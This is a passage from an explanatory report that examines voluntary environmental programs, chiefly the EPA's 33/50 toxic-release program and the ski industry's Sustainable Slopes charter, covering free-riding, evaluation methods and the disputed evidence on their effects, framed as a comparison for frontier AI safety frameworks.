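# Voluntary environmental programs started without a disaster, and what they predict for frontier AI safety frameworks

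## What voluntary environmental programs are and how their effects are measured

In a voluntary environmental program, firms pledge environmental action that the law does not require. The sponsor may be a government agency, a trade association or another body, such as a standards organization. A typical program asks a firm to sign up, to work toward a goal such as a cut in toxic emissions, and sometimes to report its progress. In return the firm gets public recognition, technical advice or, less often, some relief from regulation. Japan had local programs in the 1960s and Europe took them up in earnest in the 1970s, but the United States adopted its first voluntary pollution prevention program only in 1991, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had 28 voluntary programs in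 1996 and 87 in 2005, according to *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007). *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) points out that these programs appeal partly because an agency can often create one without waiting for the legislature, and because firms can choose how to meet the goal.

No accident prompted the best-known of these American programs, so they bear on whether industries regulate themselves well before an accident forces them to. Self-regulation means rules that firms or their trade association set and apply to themselves. An agency's program is not purely self-regulation, since the agency writes the invitation and often the goal, but each firm still decides whether to join and how much to do. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* gives some reason to doubt that industries will regulate themselves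 well without an accident. It reviews research in which a crisis often brings rival firms together, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did for US nuclear operators.

A frontier AI safety framework is a published set of rules that describes how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. These frameworks are only a few years old. Voluntary environmental programs have a much longer record, and for some of them researchers have data on both firms that joined and firms that didn't.

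### Three kinds of program

Vidovic and Khanna sort programs by what pushes a firm to act. Some programs carry an explicit reward or penalty. Under Mexico's Clean Industry Program, a firm that earns a certificate can put off inspections and possible fines, and agencies in Japan and Europe can threaten stricter rules. Industries start other programs to repair their image, often after a disaster. The US chemical industry started Responsible Care in response to the gas leak at Bhopal, India, and in such cases the disaster acts as the penalty. The remaining programs have neither a built-in incentive nor a disaster behind them, and Vidovic and Khanna place almost all US federal and state programs in this group.

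Programs do not always fit neatly into the scheme's categories. Vidovic and Khanna tested the scheme on the EPA's 33/50 program, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals and gave members a small reward in the form of certificates and a mention in its reports. Because of this reward, they studied individual plants. The EPA counted a whole company as a member even if only one of its plants took part, so a plant gained nothing extra by joining itself. Coglianese and Nash recount that before the launch, the EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the same chemicals under the Clean Air Act. Such a regulatory threat, meaning a credible prospect of binding rules if voluntary action falls short, can exist even when a program's own terms contain no penalty.

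A non-crisis program is one that starts without a triggering accident in the industry, even if other pressures are present. It may or may not have a built-in reward or penalty.

### Why firms join, and why they may then do little

Some environmental measures pay for themselves by saving energy or recovering valuable materials. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, adds two further motives for a profit-seeking firm: pressure from customers, investors, lenders and insurers, and the wish to forestall regulation or legal liability. The wish to forestall regulation appears to be strong. In a European Commission survey that Harrison cites, about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary agreements. A firm may also join a voluntary program to weaken a campaign by pressure groups for mandatory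 controls.

Coglianese and Nash report that companies that join voluntary environmental programs tend to be larger than non-members, release more toxic chemicals and face more regulation. Members also tend to spend more on advertising. Managers also influence whether a company joins. In a study of the EPA's Performance Track, a program for environmental "leaders", members stood out for how much support there was inside the company for joining.

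None of these motives guarantees that a firm will do much after it joins. The difficulty is that firms in an industry share a reputation. One study that Barnett and King cite found that when a pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, the shares of 50 rival firms fell by 1 percent as a group. One firm's good conduct can likewise benefit its rivals, which gives each firm an incentive to leave the effort to others.

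Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and a serious clean-up costs a firm $5 million. Outsiders cannot tell the firms apart, so each clean-up improves the reputation of the whole industry. That improvement is worth $2 million to each of the ten firms, including the one that paid. If all ten clean up, each receives $20 million in benefits and comes out $15 million ahead. But a firm that holds back while the other nine clean up comes out $18 million ahead. Whatever the others do, a firm's own clean-up costs it $5 million and brings it only $2 million, so it is always $3 million better off holding back. If all ten hold back for this reason, each gains nothing.

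This is free-riding, which means taking the reputation or political protection that a program gives while leaving the costly action to others. Membership alone does not prevent it. Suppose a program gives each member a badge worth $4 million with customers. If nobody checks what members do and the other nine firms clean up, a firm that joins and does nothing gets $22 million, compared with $19 million if it does the work. If the badge goes only to firms that prove their clean-up, the idle firm gets only $18 million, so it does better by cleaning up. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) build their theory of voluntary programs on this logic. A program needs a benefit that only members receive, and audits, disclosure or sanctions to stop members from shirking.

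Without such checks, the membership list may even be misleading. King and Lenox warn in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and that members may adopt a code on paper but skip the work. They also present the opposing view, that formal penalties matter less than economists suppose because embarrassment before fellow chief executives, new professional norms and shared know-how can also change conduct. In the example, embarrassment that cost an idle firm more than $3 million would have the same effect as a sanction. A dominant company may also act alone. If its own clean-up were worth $6 million to it, it would pay the $5 million whatever the other firms did. King and Lenox name DuPont as a firm with that kind of stake in the chemical industry's reputation. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether programs without sanctions change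 conduct, so the question has to be answered with data.

### From falling emissions to a program effect

Sponsors usually report how far members' emissions have fallen since some base year, but that figure alone is little evidence of what the program achieved. The program effect is the difference between what members did and what they would have done had they not joined. The latter is called the counterfactual, and researchers must estimate it because nobody can observe it. Harrison describes an even harder comparison, between the program's results and what a different policy, such as regulation, would have achieved in its place.

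Two Canadian cases in Harrison's chapter show that an unadjusted fall in releases can greatly overstate a program's effect. Members of ARET, a challenge program on toxic substances that began in 1994, reported a 67 percent cut by the end of 1998. But each facility could choose its own base year, as far back as 1988, and roughly half of the cut came before the program existed. Many people also credited Canada's compulsory register of pollutant releases with shaming firms into voluntary cuts. Facilities that reported every year from 1993 to 1998 reduced their on-site releases by 37 percent. Harrison and a co-author then excluded the pulp and paper industry, which faced new regulation, and one Quebec plant, which had changed its process after enforcement action. Releases from the remaining facilities had risen by 7 percent.

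Another invented example shows what researchers can do instead. The table gives average yearly emissions per plant.

| | Year before the program | Last year of the program | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 100 tons | 75 tons | −25 tons |
| Non-members | 60 tons | 45 tons | −15 tons |

A before-and-after estimate uses only the members and attributes their entire cut of 25 tons per plant to the program. It assumes that members would have cut nothing without the program, which is hard to believe when non-members were cutting too.

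Members were bigger polluters than non-members before the program began. Comparing the two groups only in the last year ignores that difference and gives 75 − 45 = 30 tons, so the program seems to have raised emissions.

Difference-in-differences compares the two changes:

(75 − 100) − (45 − 60) = −25 + 15 = −10 tons.

The non-members' fall of 15 tons is used as an estimate of what the members would have done anyway, so only the remaining 10 tons are attributed to the program. The estimate is right if both groups' emissions would have changed by the same amount without the program, an assumption economists call parallel trends. *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists two more conditions. One is that no firm changes its emissions in anticipation of the program, which fails if firms delay planned cuts until they can claim credit for them. The other is that the program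 does not affect non-members. If some non-members take it as a sign of coming regulation and cut their emissions too, the comparison understates the program's effect.

Whether trends are parallel also depends on the unit of measurement, a weakness that *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) stresses. In the table, members and non-members both cut emissions by exactly a quarter. An analyst working in tons finds an effect of 10 tons per plant, while one working in percentages finds no effect, and two years of data are not enough to determine which is right.

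All of this requires data on non-members, which many programs never gathered. Coglianese recalls in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the EPA did not track the emissions of firms outside Performance Track, so it could never show that the program had caused an improvement. Research on toxic chemicals has better data because US law requires plants to report their releases of listed chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), and members and non-members file the same reports. However, plants supply their own figures, and some are estimates rather than measurements.

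### Self-selection and two attempts to repair it

Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members before the program starts. This self-selection can bias even a difference-in-differences estimate. Suppose the table included one earlier year, in which members emitted 125 tons and non-members 75. Members would then have been cutting 25 tons a year and non-members 15 before the program began, and the program would have added nothing to that 10-ton difference.

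The usual worry is that firms already reducing their pollution join to get credit for it, which makes a program look more effective than it is. Harrison notes that a program's effect can also be underestimated. If the firms that join are those that would have done least on their own, perhaps because they need the program's help, then non-members cut more than members would have without the program, and the estimate is too low. In the example, if members would have cut only 5 tons without the program, it caused 20 tons of their cuts, twice the difference-in-differences estimate. Harrison thinks overestimation is more likely when a program offers recognition but no subsidy.

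One way to make the comparison fairer is matching, in which researchers pair each member with a non-member that has similar traits, such as industry, size and past emissions. When there are many traits, researchers often combine them into a "propensity score", the estimated probability that a plant with those traits would join, and pair plants with similar scores. Parallel trends then need to hold only among similar plants. If the non-members that also began near 100 tons fell to 77, the estimated effect shrinks from 10 tons to 2. But researchers can match only on traits in the data, and a register of emissions does not record whether a plant's managers care about the environment.

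An instrumental variable, or instrument, is meant to deal with such hidden traits. It affects whether a plant joins but has no other connection with the plant's emissions. In a hypothetical example, an agency picks half of all plants by lottery and invites only those. Forty percent of the invited plants join, compared with 10 percent of the others. Emissions fall by an average of 18.5 tons at invited plants and 17 tons at the rest. The two halves differ only by chance, so the extra 1.5 tons must come from the additional 30 percent of plants that joined because they were invited, which is an average of 1.5 ÷ 0.3 = 5 tons for each of those plants.

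Real programs rarely provide a variable as random as a lottery. Vidovic and Khanna predicted joining partly from whether the parent company was in the first group the EPA invited. But that group consisted of the 600 companies with the largest releases, so the instrument works only if the statistical controls remove the link between a company's size and its plants' later emissions. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, who studied two climate programs in *Corporate Environmental Behavior*, had trouble finding any variable that met the requirement. They came to trust matching more, although it doesn't correct for hidden differences.

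### No significant effect and no effect

Many studies of voluntary programs find no statistically significant effect. An estimate is usually called significant if chance would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5 percent of the time if the true effect were zero. An estimate can fail that test because the effect is tiny or because the data are too noisy to reveal a large one. For example, an estimated cut of 10 tons with a margin of error of 14 tons either way is not significant, but it is compatible with a cut of 24 tons. If the estimate were half a ton with a margin of 1 ton, it would still not be significant, but it would rule out a large effect.

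The distinction matters when reading Vidovic and Khanna, who conclude that joining 33/50 was not associated with a decline in a plant's emissions. In their first model, members' emissions are about 43 percent below the level otherwise expected, with a 95 percent range from roughly 75 percent below to 29 percent above. The reduction is statistically significant in one of their three main models. A larger sample of 8,583 plants also showed no significant reduction, which supports their conclusion, but the main estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. Other researchers found that the program cut emissions, so the evidence remains divided.

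Morgenstern and colleagues estimate that two federal climate programs changed members' fuel and electricity spending by no more than 10 percent, and probably by less than 5 percent. This is more informative than other weak results because it gives policymakers an upper limit on the effect they can expect. That limit does not by itself settle whether a program deserves its budget, and Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, argue against abolishing such programs merely because members' behavior changes little. A statistically significant effect can also be small. Coglianese and Nash note that in one of the more sophisticated studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified facilities spent an average of one week less in breach of the law than other facilities did.

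## The EPA's 33/50 program on toxic chemicals

The 33/50 program, which ran from 1991 to 1995, was the EPA's first formal attempt to persuade companies to cut pollution more than the law required. Economists have studied it more than any other voluntary environmental program but still disagree about whether joining it made a company pollute less.

The 33/50 program took its name from its two national goals for releases of 17 toxic chemicals, a 33 percent cut by the end of 1992 and a 50 percent cut by the end of 1995. The EPA measured both cuts from 1988, three years before the program began. The chemicals included benzene, mercury, lead, cyanides and several common solvents. *Is there Life after Death* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2016) says the EPA chose them because they were hazardous, because industry discharged them in large quantities and because the agency thought firms could feasibly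 cut them.

The EPA first wrote to the chief executives of the largest polluters and approached smaller ones later. It invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined, according to *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008). Large polluters were much more likely to join. *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) reports that 328 of the first 600 companies joined, compared with 819 of the 5,400 that the EPA approached in July 1991. Members were a small minority of the invited companies but produced about 59 percent of the 1990 releases.

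Joining committed a company to very little. Members had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, but the EPA did not require a specific target, though more than 82 percent included one. The EPA did not penalize companies that declined to join, missed their goals or dropped out. It offered members workshops on pollution prevention and access to an information exchange, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, although non-members could also use much of the technical information. A company that eliminated its releases of the chemicals, or cut them by more than 100 million pounds, earned a special certificate. Innes and Sam found little evidence that the wider public noticed, and even a researcher had to make an effort to obtain the members' names.

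### A public register with a disaster behind it

The EPA could use a 1988 baseline because plants were already reporting their emissions to the TRI. Congress created this register through the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people in December 1984. When 33/50 began, the register covered about 320 chemicals. The figures had been public since 1989 and had brought some companies bad publicity.

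33/50 still counts as a non-crisis program because no accident prompted the EPA to launch it and the companies it invited ranged from food processors to instrument makers. But Bhopal influenced the program through the register, which gave the EPA its only ranking of polluters to guide its invitations and its only independent way to follow their progress. Congress had also classed the 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990, so companies expected binding technology standards for them around the end of the decade.

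Members and non-members reported to the same register and faced the same prospect of regulation, so a fair comparison between them measures what membership added to those pressures. It does not show what a voluntary program would achieve among firms that publish nothing and expect no rules.

### How much of the fall the program can claim

*33/50 Program: The Final Record* (EPA, 1999) declared the program's goals "met and exceeded". It reported that national releases reached the 50 percent reduction target in 1994, a year early, and that members had cut their releases by 51 percent and non-members by 38 percent.

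Part of the fall in releases came before the program could have caused it. In Bi and Khanna's data, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 57.6 percent between 1988 and 1995, but they were already down by 29.5 percent in 1991, the year the program launched. The EPA's count was more favorable to the program and placed 72 percent of the total fall after 1991. On either count, a company could join after it had already met a good part of the goal.

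A treaty also caused some of the reductions. Governments had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and 1,1,1-trichloroethane, because they damage the ozone layer. These two made up about 14 percent of releases in 1988. During the program their releases fell by 86 percent, while releases of the other 15 fell by 40 percent. Because the EPA counted total pounds, a company that used a lot of these two chemicals could report a large cut just by preparing for the phase-out.

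A comparison with other chemicals on the register is more favorable to the program. Innes and Sam report that between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 33/50 chemicals fell by more than 45 percent, even excluding the two ozone-depleting ones, while releases of other TRI chemicals fell by 25 percent. However, the EPA had picked chemicals it thought firms could cut, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to the program.

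### Estimates of a substantial effect

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, used data on chemical companies from 1989 to 1993 and found that membership significantly reduced releases. Innes and Sam put the reduction at a little under 19 percent.

Emissions were falling throughout industry in those years. Economists can separate this general decline from a program effect with year effects, which are terms in a model that absorb whatever changed all firms' emissions in a given year. In an earlier study of whole companies, published in 2007, Vidovic and Khanna covered more industries and allowed for year effects and for cuts made before the launch. The effect that Khanna and Damon had found then disappeared. (The two Khannas are different economists. Madhu Khanna wrote with Damon and with Bi, and Neha Khanna with Vidovic.)

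Innes and Sam also included year effects and still found a large reduction. They followed 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995, about half of them members, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They corrected for self-selection using each firm's estimated probability of joining. In the model their tests favored, membership lowered a firm's releases by 0.348 million weighted pounds in 1992, 0.356 million in 1993, 0.342 million in 1994 and 0.407 million in 1995. The 1995 reduction equals 45 percent of the average member's 1990 releases, which were 0.897 million weighted pounds.

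Only the change in 1992 is statistically significant, and it makes up about 85 percent of the total. Members may have started with the cheapest measures and then run out of them. Or they may have joined in 1991 because they already planned cuts for the following year. The correction is supposed to remove hidden differences of this kind, but it may not remove them entirely.

*Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) argues that research should look at individual plants, because member companies did not necessarily enroll all of theirs. According to a 2008 draft of the paper, member companies owned 5,852 plants, but only 1,033 took part. Participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than other plants. Counting every plant of a member company as a participant weakened the estimated effect, as one would expect if many of those plants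 had made no special effort.

The 2008 draft reports that participation lowered a plant's emissions by about an extra 30 percent each year when measured by the plant's own status, and by about 6 percent when measured by the company's. The effect extended to the fifteen chemicals that the treaty did not cover. The effect came from plants that joined in 1991, and those that joined later made no significant extra cuts.

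The higher figure is hard to take literally. An extra cut of 30 percent a year would leave a plant's emissions 83 percent below what they would otherwise have been after five years. In a large sample that Vidovic and Khanna assembled from the same register, participating plants cut their releases by 50.9 percent between 1991 and 1995, and other plants by 38.6 percent. Participants' emissions were therefore about 20 percent lower than if they had only matched the other plants' cuts. For the effect to be 83 percent, participants' emissions would have had to rise steeply without the program while other plants' emissions fell. The draft's evidence that participants cut more is therefore stronger than its evidence of how much more.

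### Fewer inspections for members

The EPA said that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning it would neither single out companies that refused nor go easier on those that accepted. Innes and Sam suspected that regulators rewarded members anyway, and tested this with records of Clean Air Act inspections and enforcement actions at 1,257 plants.

They estimate that by 1995 membership had reduced the number of inspections at a plant by 37 percent. In a second model, which considers only whether inspectors came at all during the year, the reduction is 26 percent. The likelihood of an enforcement action, which can be anything from a notice of violation to a lawsuit, fell by 44 percent. All of these estimates account for a plant's previous emissions, so they do not simply reflect inspectors spending less time on plants that had become cleaner.

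Companies may have foreseen this benefit. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than a similar firm that had not. Firms with more past inspections were also more likely to join. The study found no sign that companies joined to attract environmentally minded customers, although earlier studies had suggested they did.

The unadjusted figures are less striking. The average number of inspections per plant rose by the same small amount among members and non-members, but the share of plants inspected at least once in a year fell from 32 to 30 percent among members and rose from 25 to 28 percent among non-members. The paper's explanation is that the simple averages hide the benefit because members were much larger firms and inspectors were paying more attention to large firms in those years. Inspectors may also have taken membership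 as a sign of good management and inspected other plants instead, without anyone intending to reward members.

If members could expect fewer inspections, for whatever reason, 33/50 was not quite the program without rewards or penalties that Vidovic and Khanna set out to study. Any cuts it produced may have depended on regulators having the power to inspect and choosing to use it less.

### A null result with wide margins

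Vidovic and Khanna limited their main analysis to 2,034 plants whose parent companies had joined. Of these, 126 had made their own commitment to the EPA and 1,908 had not. They tested whether the 126 had lower emissions of the 17 chemicals than the others, after allowing for each plant's emissions in the previous year, its total toxic releases, its surroundings and the general trend.

Their models use the natural logarithm of emissions, so the coefficient on participation has to be converted. A coefficient *b* means that emissions differ by *e*<sup>*b*</sup> − 1. In the first model *b* is −0.563, and *e*<sup>−0.563</sup> is 0.57, which is where the estimated reduction of 43 percent comes from. The standard error, which measures the estimate's imprecision, is 0.418. The 95 percent range for the coefficient extends 1.96 standard errors either way:

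−0.563 ± 1.96 × 0.418 = −1.382 to 0.256.

The table converts this range and those of the other two models, which add enforcement actions or inspections.

| Model | Coefficient | Standard error | Difference in emissions | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither included | −0.563 | 0.418 | −43% | −75% to +29% |
| With enforcement actions | −0.535 | 0.400 | −41% | −73% to +28% |
| With inspections | −0.836 | 0.420 | −57% | −81% to −1% |

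The reduction in the model with inspections is barely statistically significant. The other two ranges include both zero and the 45 percent cut that Innes and Sam estimated, so Vidovic and Khanna's negative conclusion is stronger than their results support.

The numbers also don't establish a large effect. Between 1991 and 1995, the 126 participating plants cut their total releases by 46.3 percent, and the other plants cut theirs by 42.8 percent. Most of the estimated 43 percent effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments, which are uncertain. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis for "Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement"*, allowed for the possibility that a plant's total toxic releases, and the share of them that faced future air rules, changed along with its 33/50 emissions. The coefficients shrank to between −0.10 and −0.38, and none was significant. The smallest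 corresponds to a cut of 10 percent, with a range from a 63 percent cut to a 120 percent increase.

The larger sample of 8,583 plants, which included companies that had not joined, did not give a more precise estimate. The first model gives a 40 percent reduction, but the range runs from an 84 percent reduction to a 129 percent increase, which is too wide to show whether the program worked.

Bi and Khanna describe the findings of Gamper-Rabindran's 2006 study, *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, as more mixed than the null results it often appears alongside. Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that the program significantly reduced releases in some industries but not others. The results varied similarly between releases to air, water and land. Without data on individual plants, she had to assume that every plant of a member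 company took part. If most did not, the true effect on participating plants could have been larger than she estimated.

### Why the estimates differ

The 2007 study did not reproduce Khanna and Damon's result because it included year effects, which account for the general decline in emissions. Innes and Sam, Bi and Khanna, and Vidovic and Khanna all allowed for that decline, so it does not explain the later disagreement.

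A more important difference is the choice of comparison group. In Vidovic and Khanna's main analysis, the non-participating plants belonged to companies that had signed up. Vidovic and Khanna point out that a company could pledge a cut without any of its plants making a separate commitment, leaving its plants to deliver the cut between them. Some of the non-participating plants may therefore have been reducing emissions because of the program. The comparison shows whether a plant's own commitment added anything to its company's pledge, so even a precise estimate of zero would not rule out that the companies' pledges reduced emissions.

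The results also depend on which companies are studied. Vidovic and Khanna used publicly traded companies for their main sample because they needed financial data. The table shows how far releases of the 17 chemicals fell between 1991 and 1995 in that sample and in the EPA's full data.

| Group | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the main sample (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
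| All companies in the EPA's data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Plants in the main sample (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% |
| All plants of member companies (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% |

Participants did clearly better than non-participants in the full data, but hardly better, or slightly worse, in the main sample. Vidovic and Khanna acknowledge that the main sample may not be representative, which is why they assembled the larger one. Innes and Sam also used publicly traded companies, but their data do show a difference. The average member cut its releases by 50 percent between 1991 and 1995, compared with 34 percent for the average non-member.

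Innes and Sam's larger estimate may be partly due to their main model measuring releases in pounds. Members started with almost eight times the releases of non-members, 0.897 million weighted pounds compared with 0.116 million. If both groups had cut their releases by 40 percent for reasons unrelated to the program, members' releases would have fallen by 0.36 million pounds and non-members' by 0.05 million. A simple comparison in pounds would then wrongly show a program effect of 0.31 million pounds, about three quarters of the effect that Innes and Sam report. Their model adjusts for firm size and other traits, so the real distortion may be smaller. Members also made larger percentage cuts, which suggests that units don't explain the whole difference. Still, the 45 percent figure is probably toward the upper end of what the data support.

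Finally, the studies used different instruments to predict which plants would join. Bi and Khanna decided against using the cuts that plants had made between 1988 and 1990, because a statistical test indicated that those cuts were related to later emissions in ways other than through joining. Vidovic and Khanna did use them, along with the first-round invitation and the plant's share of its company's releases, and their own tests showed no such problem. But none of the three variables predicted joining very well, and even the strongest, the plant's share of releases, was significant only at the 10 percent level. Weak instruments produce imprecise estimates, which helps explain the wide ranges.

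The results are also fragile. When Vidovic and Khanna applied Bi and Khanna's method to their own data, participation was associated with higher emissions, again at the 10 percent significance level. Both teams studied the same program and used the same register and list of participating plants.

The full data show that members cut more than non-members, and several careful studies attribute at least part of that gap to the program. Other studies do not reliably find an effect after adjusting for self-selection. The evidence is therefore consistent with a moderate effect or none, and gives little support to any exact figure.

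### Credit for old cuts

Because the baseline was 1988, a company could free-ride by claiming credit for cuts it had made by 1990 and doing nothing more. If many members did this, members' emissions should have fallen faster than non-members' before the program began.

Innes and Sam, by contrast, found that members in their sample reduced releases by 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, while non-members reduced theirs by 35.5 percent. In their most detailed model, firms that had made smaller cuts earlier were somewhat more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the EPA's technical help.

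Vidovic and Khanna's results depend on which firms and plants they compare. Companies that had made larger cuts earlier were more likely to join, but this pattern faded once Vidovic and Khanna controlled for which companies were invited first. Among plants owned by member companies, earlier cuts made no significant difference to whether a plant took part. In the larger sample of plants, those that had cut more before 1991 were more likely to take part. Some members may well have joined to get credit for old cuts, but the evidence from the studies is mixed on whether this was typical.

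Firms could also free-ride by joining late, once the program had a good reputation. Bi and Khanna expected smaller polluters to do this, and they found that late joiners made no significant extra cuts. That finding is consistent with free-riding, but also with late joiners having had less time and less to cut.

### After 1995

The EPA ended the program on schedule in 1995. Members that had acted only for the recognition might then have relaxed their efforts, but cuts that came from installing new equipment or training staff to look for savings should have lasted.

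Hoang and colleagues followed about 20,000 plants until 2013. Using a difference-in-differences method, they estimated that participants' toxicity-weighted releases of the 17 chemicals were 25 percent lower during the program, 33 percent lower from 1996 to 2004 and 28 percent lower from 2005 to 2013. The three figures do not differ significantly, so the researchers conclude that the reductions persisted. Participants' and nonparticipants' emissions followed similar trends before the launch, though the researchers had only three years of data for this check.

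In the same paper, participants' releases of TRI chemicals that 33/50 did not cover were 10 percent lower during the program, 26 percent lower in the following period and 58 percent lower after 2005. The paper interprets this as a spillover, in which firms applied what they had learned to other pollutants. But the gap kept widening for 18 years after the program ended, and it became larger for these chemicals than for those the program targeted. Participants' releases may have followed a different trend for reasons unrelated to 33/50, such as the products the firms made or the plants they were closing.

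An instrument should help with this problem. Hoang and colleagues used the EPA's invitation to the first 600 companies as their instrument, and the estimated cut in the 17 chemicals rose to 66 percent during the program and more than 90 percent afterwards. They defended this choice by saying that the EPA had picked those companies for their rank in *Fortune* magazine, not for their emissions. But in *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* (2017), the same three researchers, McGuire, Hoang and Prakash, write that the EPA picked the companies for their emissions. They therefore add a control for each company's emissions in 1990. They also report that Bi and Khanna found no effect in the years just after the program ended.

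A later paper by the same team, *Reducing Toxic Chemical Pollution in Response to Multiple Information Signals* (Hoang, McGuire and Prakash, 2018), considers 33/50 alongside the EPA's publication of toxicity data for each chemical. The two could give a firm conflicting incentives. The program set its goal in total pounds, so a member could make progress by cutting a large volume of a milder chemical without reducing a small volume of a very toxic one.

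Researchers have also studied the program's effects on environmental management and innovation. Sam, Innes and Khanna examined its link with environmental management in *How do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Work*. A later version of their work, which Bi and Khanna summarize, found that members were more likely to adopt a formal system for improving environmental quality, and that this system contributed to lower emissions. Hoang and colleagues report that Carrión-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013) found that members filed more environmental patents while the program ran but fewer after it ended.

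Most of the practical changes that a factory makes don't appear in patents. Eaton, a manufacturer that joined the program in 1991, looked for substitutes for the chlorinated solvents it used to clean metal parts. Kodak could not find a substitute for one of its solvents, so it changed its equipment and processes instead. The EPA calls such steps source reduction and ranks them first, followed by recycling waste, burning it for energy and treating it.

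McGuire and colleagues compared these methods at about 12,000 plants. During the program, membership raised the probability that a plant would adopt a new source reduction measure for the 17 chemicals by 9 percentage points. From 1996 to 2004 it lowered that probability by 5 points, and after that it had no significant effect. Membership had a much larger effect on the use of treatment, the EPA's least favored option, raising its probability by 35 points during the program, 31 points in the next period and 24 points in the last. The program's goal was only an amount of pollution, so it gave companies no reason to prefer prevention, and the researchers suspect that many chose the simplest and cheapest method.

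Source reduction measures can keep working after a plant stops adding new ones, so the drop in source reduction does not mean that its benefits vanished. Plants did not report these practices systematically before 1991, so nobody can check whether members were already ahead of nonmembers when they joined.

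## The ski industry's Sustainable Slopes program

The National Ski Areas Association, the US ski industry's trade association, launched the Sustainable Slopes environmental program in June 2000 with several federal agencies as partners. Participating resorts had no numerical goal and no public register to report to, whereas the 33/50 program had national goals and anyone could follow its members' emissions in the TRI. The first study of Sustainable Slopes found that members had worse environmental ratings than other resorts and concluded that they were free-riding, which the ratings only partly support.

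### What the resorts pledged

The program began with an environmental charter. The National Ski Areas Association invited more than a thousand people to comment on its principles, and about 200 did over nine months. Twelve organizations became partners, including the EPA, the Forest Service, the Department of Energy and the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group. They agreed to support the work and lend their expertise, but the charter gave them no role in monitoring resorts.

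A resort joined by endorsing the charter and committing to carry out its principles "over time". The principles covered 21 areas of practice, according to the National Ski Areas Association's *Ski Industry Releases Environmental Report* (2002). Typical ones were to reduce the energy that lifts use and to make snow with less water. Under each principle the charter listed options, from buying wind power to encouraging guests to reuse trail maps, but it set no amounts or deadlines. A resort could satisfy some principles, such as the one to "meet or exceed" water quality requirements, just by obeying the law. According to a footnote, the principles created no legal liability and were not to be used against a resort in court.

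The association encouraged resorts to audit themselves and provided a form for an annual self-assessment. Resorts that didn't fill it in faced no consequences. According to Rivera and De Leon (2004) in *Is Greener Whiter?*, the program lacked specific environmental standards, third-party oversight and sanctions for poor performance. Hoover notes in *Skiing in the Time of Climate Change* that a resort could use the program's logo without starting any environmental projects. Hoover also quotes Bob Sachs, a former EPA official, who called the charter groundbreaking for the breadth of its content but thought the challenge would be carrying it out.

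Joining therefore required little of resorts, and many joined. By June 2002 the charter had 173 endorsers, which together received more than 72 percent of the country's skier and snowboarder visits.

### Proposed limits on expansion

The Forest Service was the industry's landlord as well as its partner. About 90 percent of ski areas in the western United States lease public land from it, according to an environmental campaigner quoted in Trellis' *Ski Areas Graded on Environmental Practices*. By law the agency revises its land-use plan for each national forest roughly every 15 years, and the plan determines where resorts may expand.

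In August 1999 the U.S. Forest Service published a draft plan for the White River National Forest in Colorado. The forest contains 12 ski resorts, including Vail and Aspen, and provides 13 percent of the nation's downhill skiing, according to the agency's *Record of Decision for the Land and Resource Management Plan* (2002). The agency's preferred option, Alternative D, would have confined every resort to its current permit area. *Ski Resorts and National Forests* (Briggs, 2000) reports that Vail, Keystone and Breckenridge opposed it, along with developers, business groups and both of Colorado's senators. Vail Resorts mailed fliers claiming that the plan would freeze ski development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Target New Forestry Plan*. That was an exaggeration, because many resorts still had undeveloped terrain inside their permit areas.

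Rivera (2011) treats Sustainable Slopes as one of the industry's "resistance strategies" against stricter forest plans, in a book chapter that reuses the earlier study's title, *Is greener whiter?* The association's board adopted the charter's mission and vision statements two months after the draft plan came out, and the finished charter appeared five weeks after the public comment period closed. This timing fits Rivera's account but doesn't prove a motive, because the industry could have had other reasons to act. Environmental groups had been pressing resorts about sprawl, water and wildlife since the start of the 1990s, and the industry knew from surveys that skiers cared about such things.

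The White River plan was a regulatory threat because it made binding limits a real possibility while the association was writing its charter. The agency was revising a 1984 plan on its normal schedule, not responding to an accident. It was mainly worried about gradual damage from a growing number of visitors, many of them hikers, cyclists and drivers who cut illegal trails.

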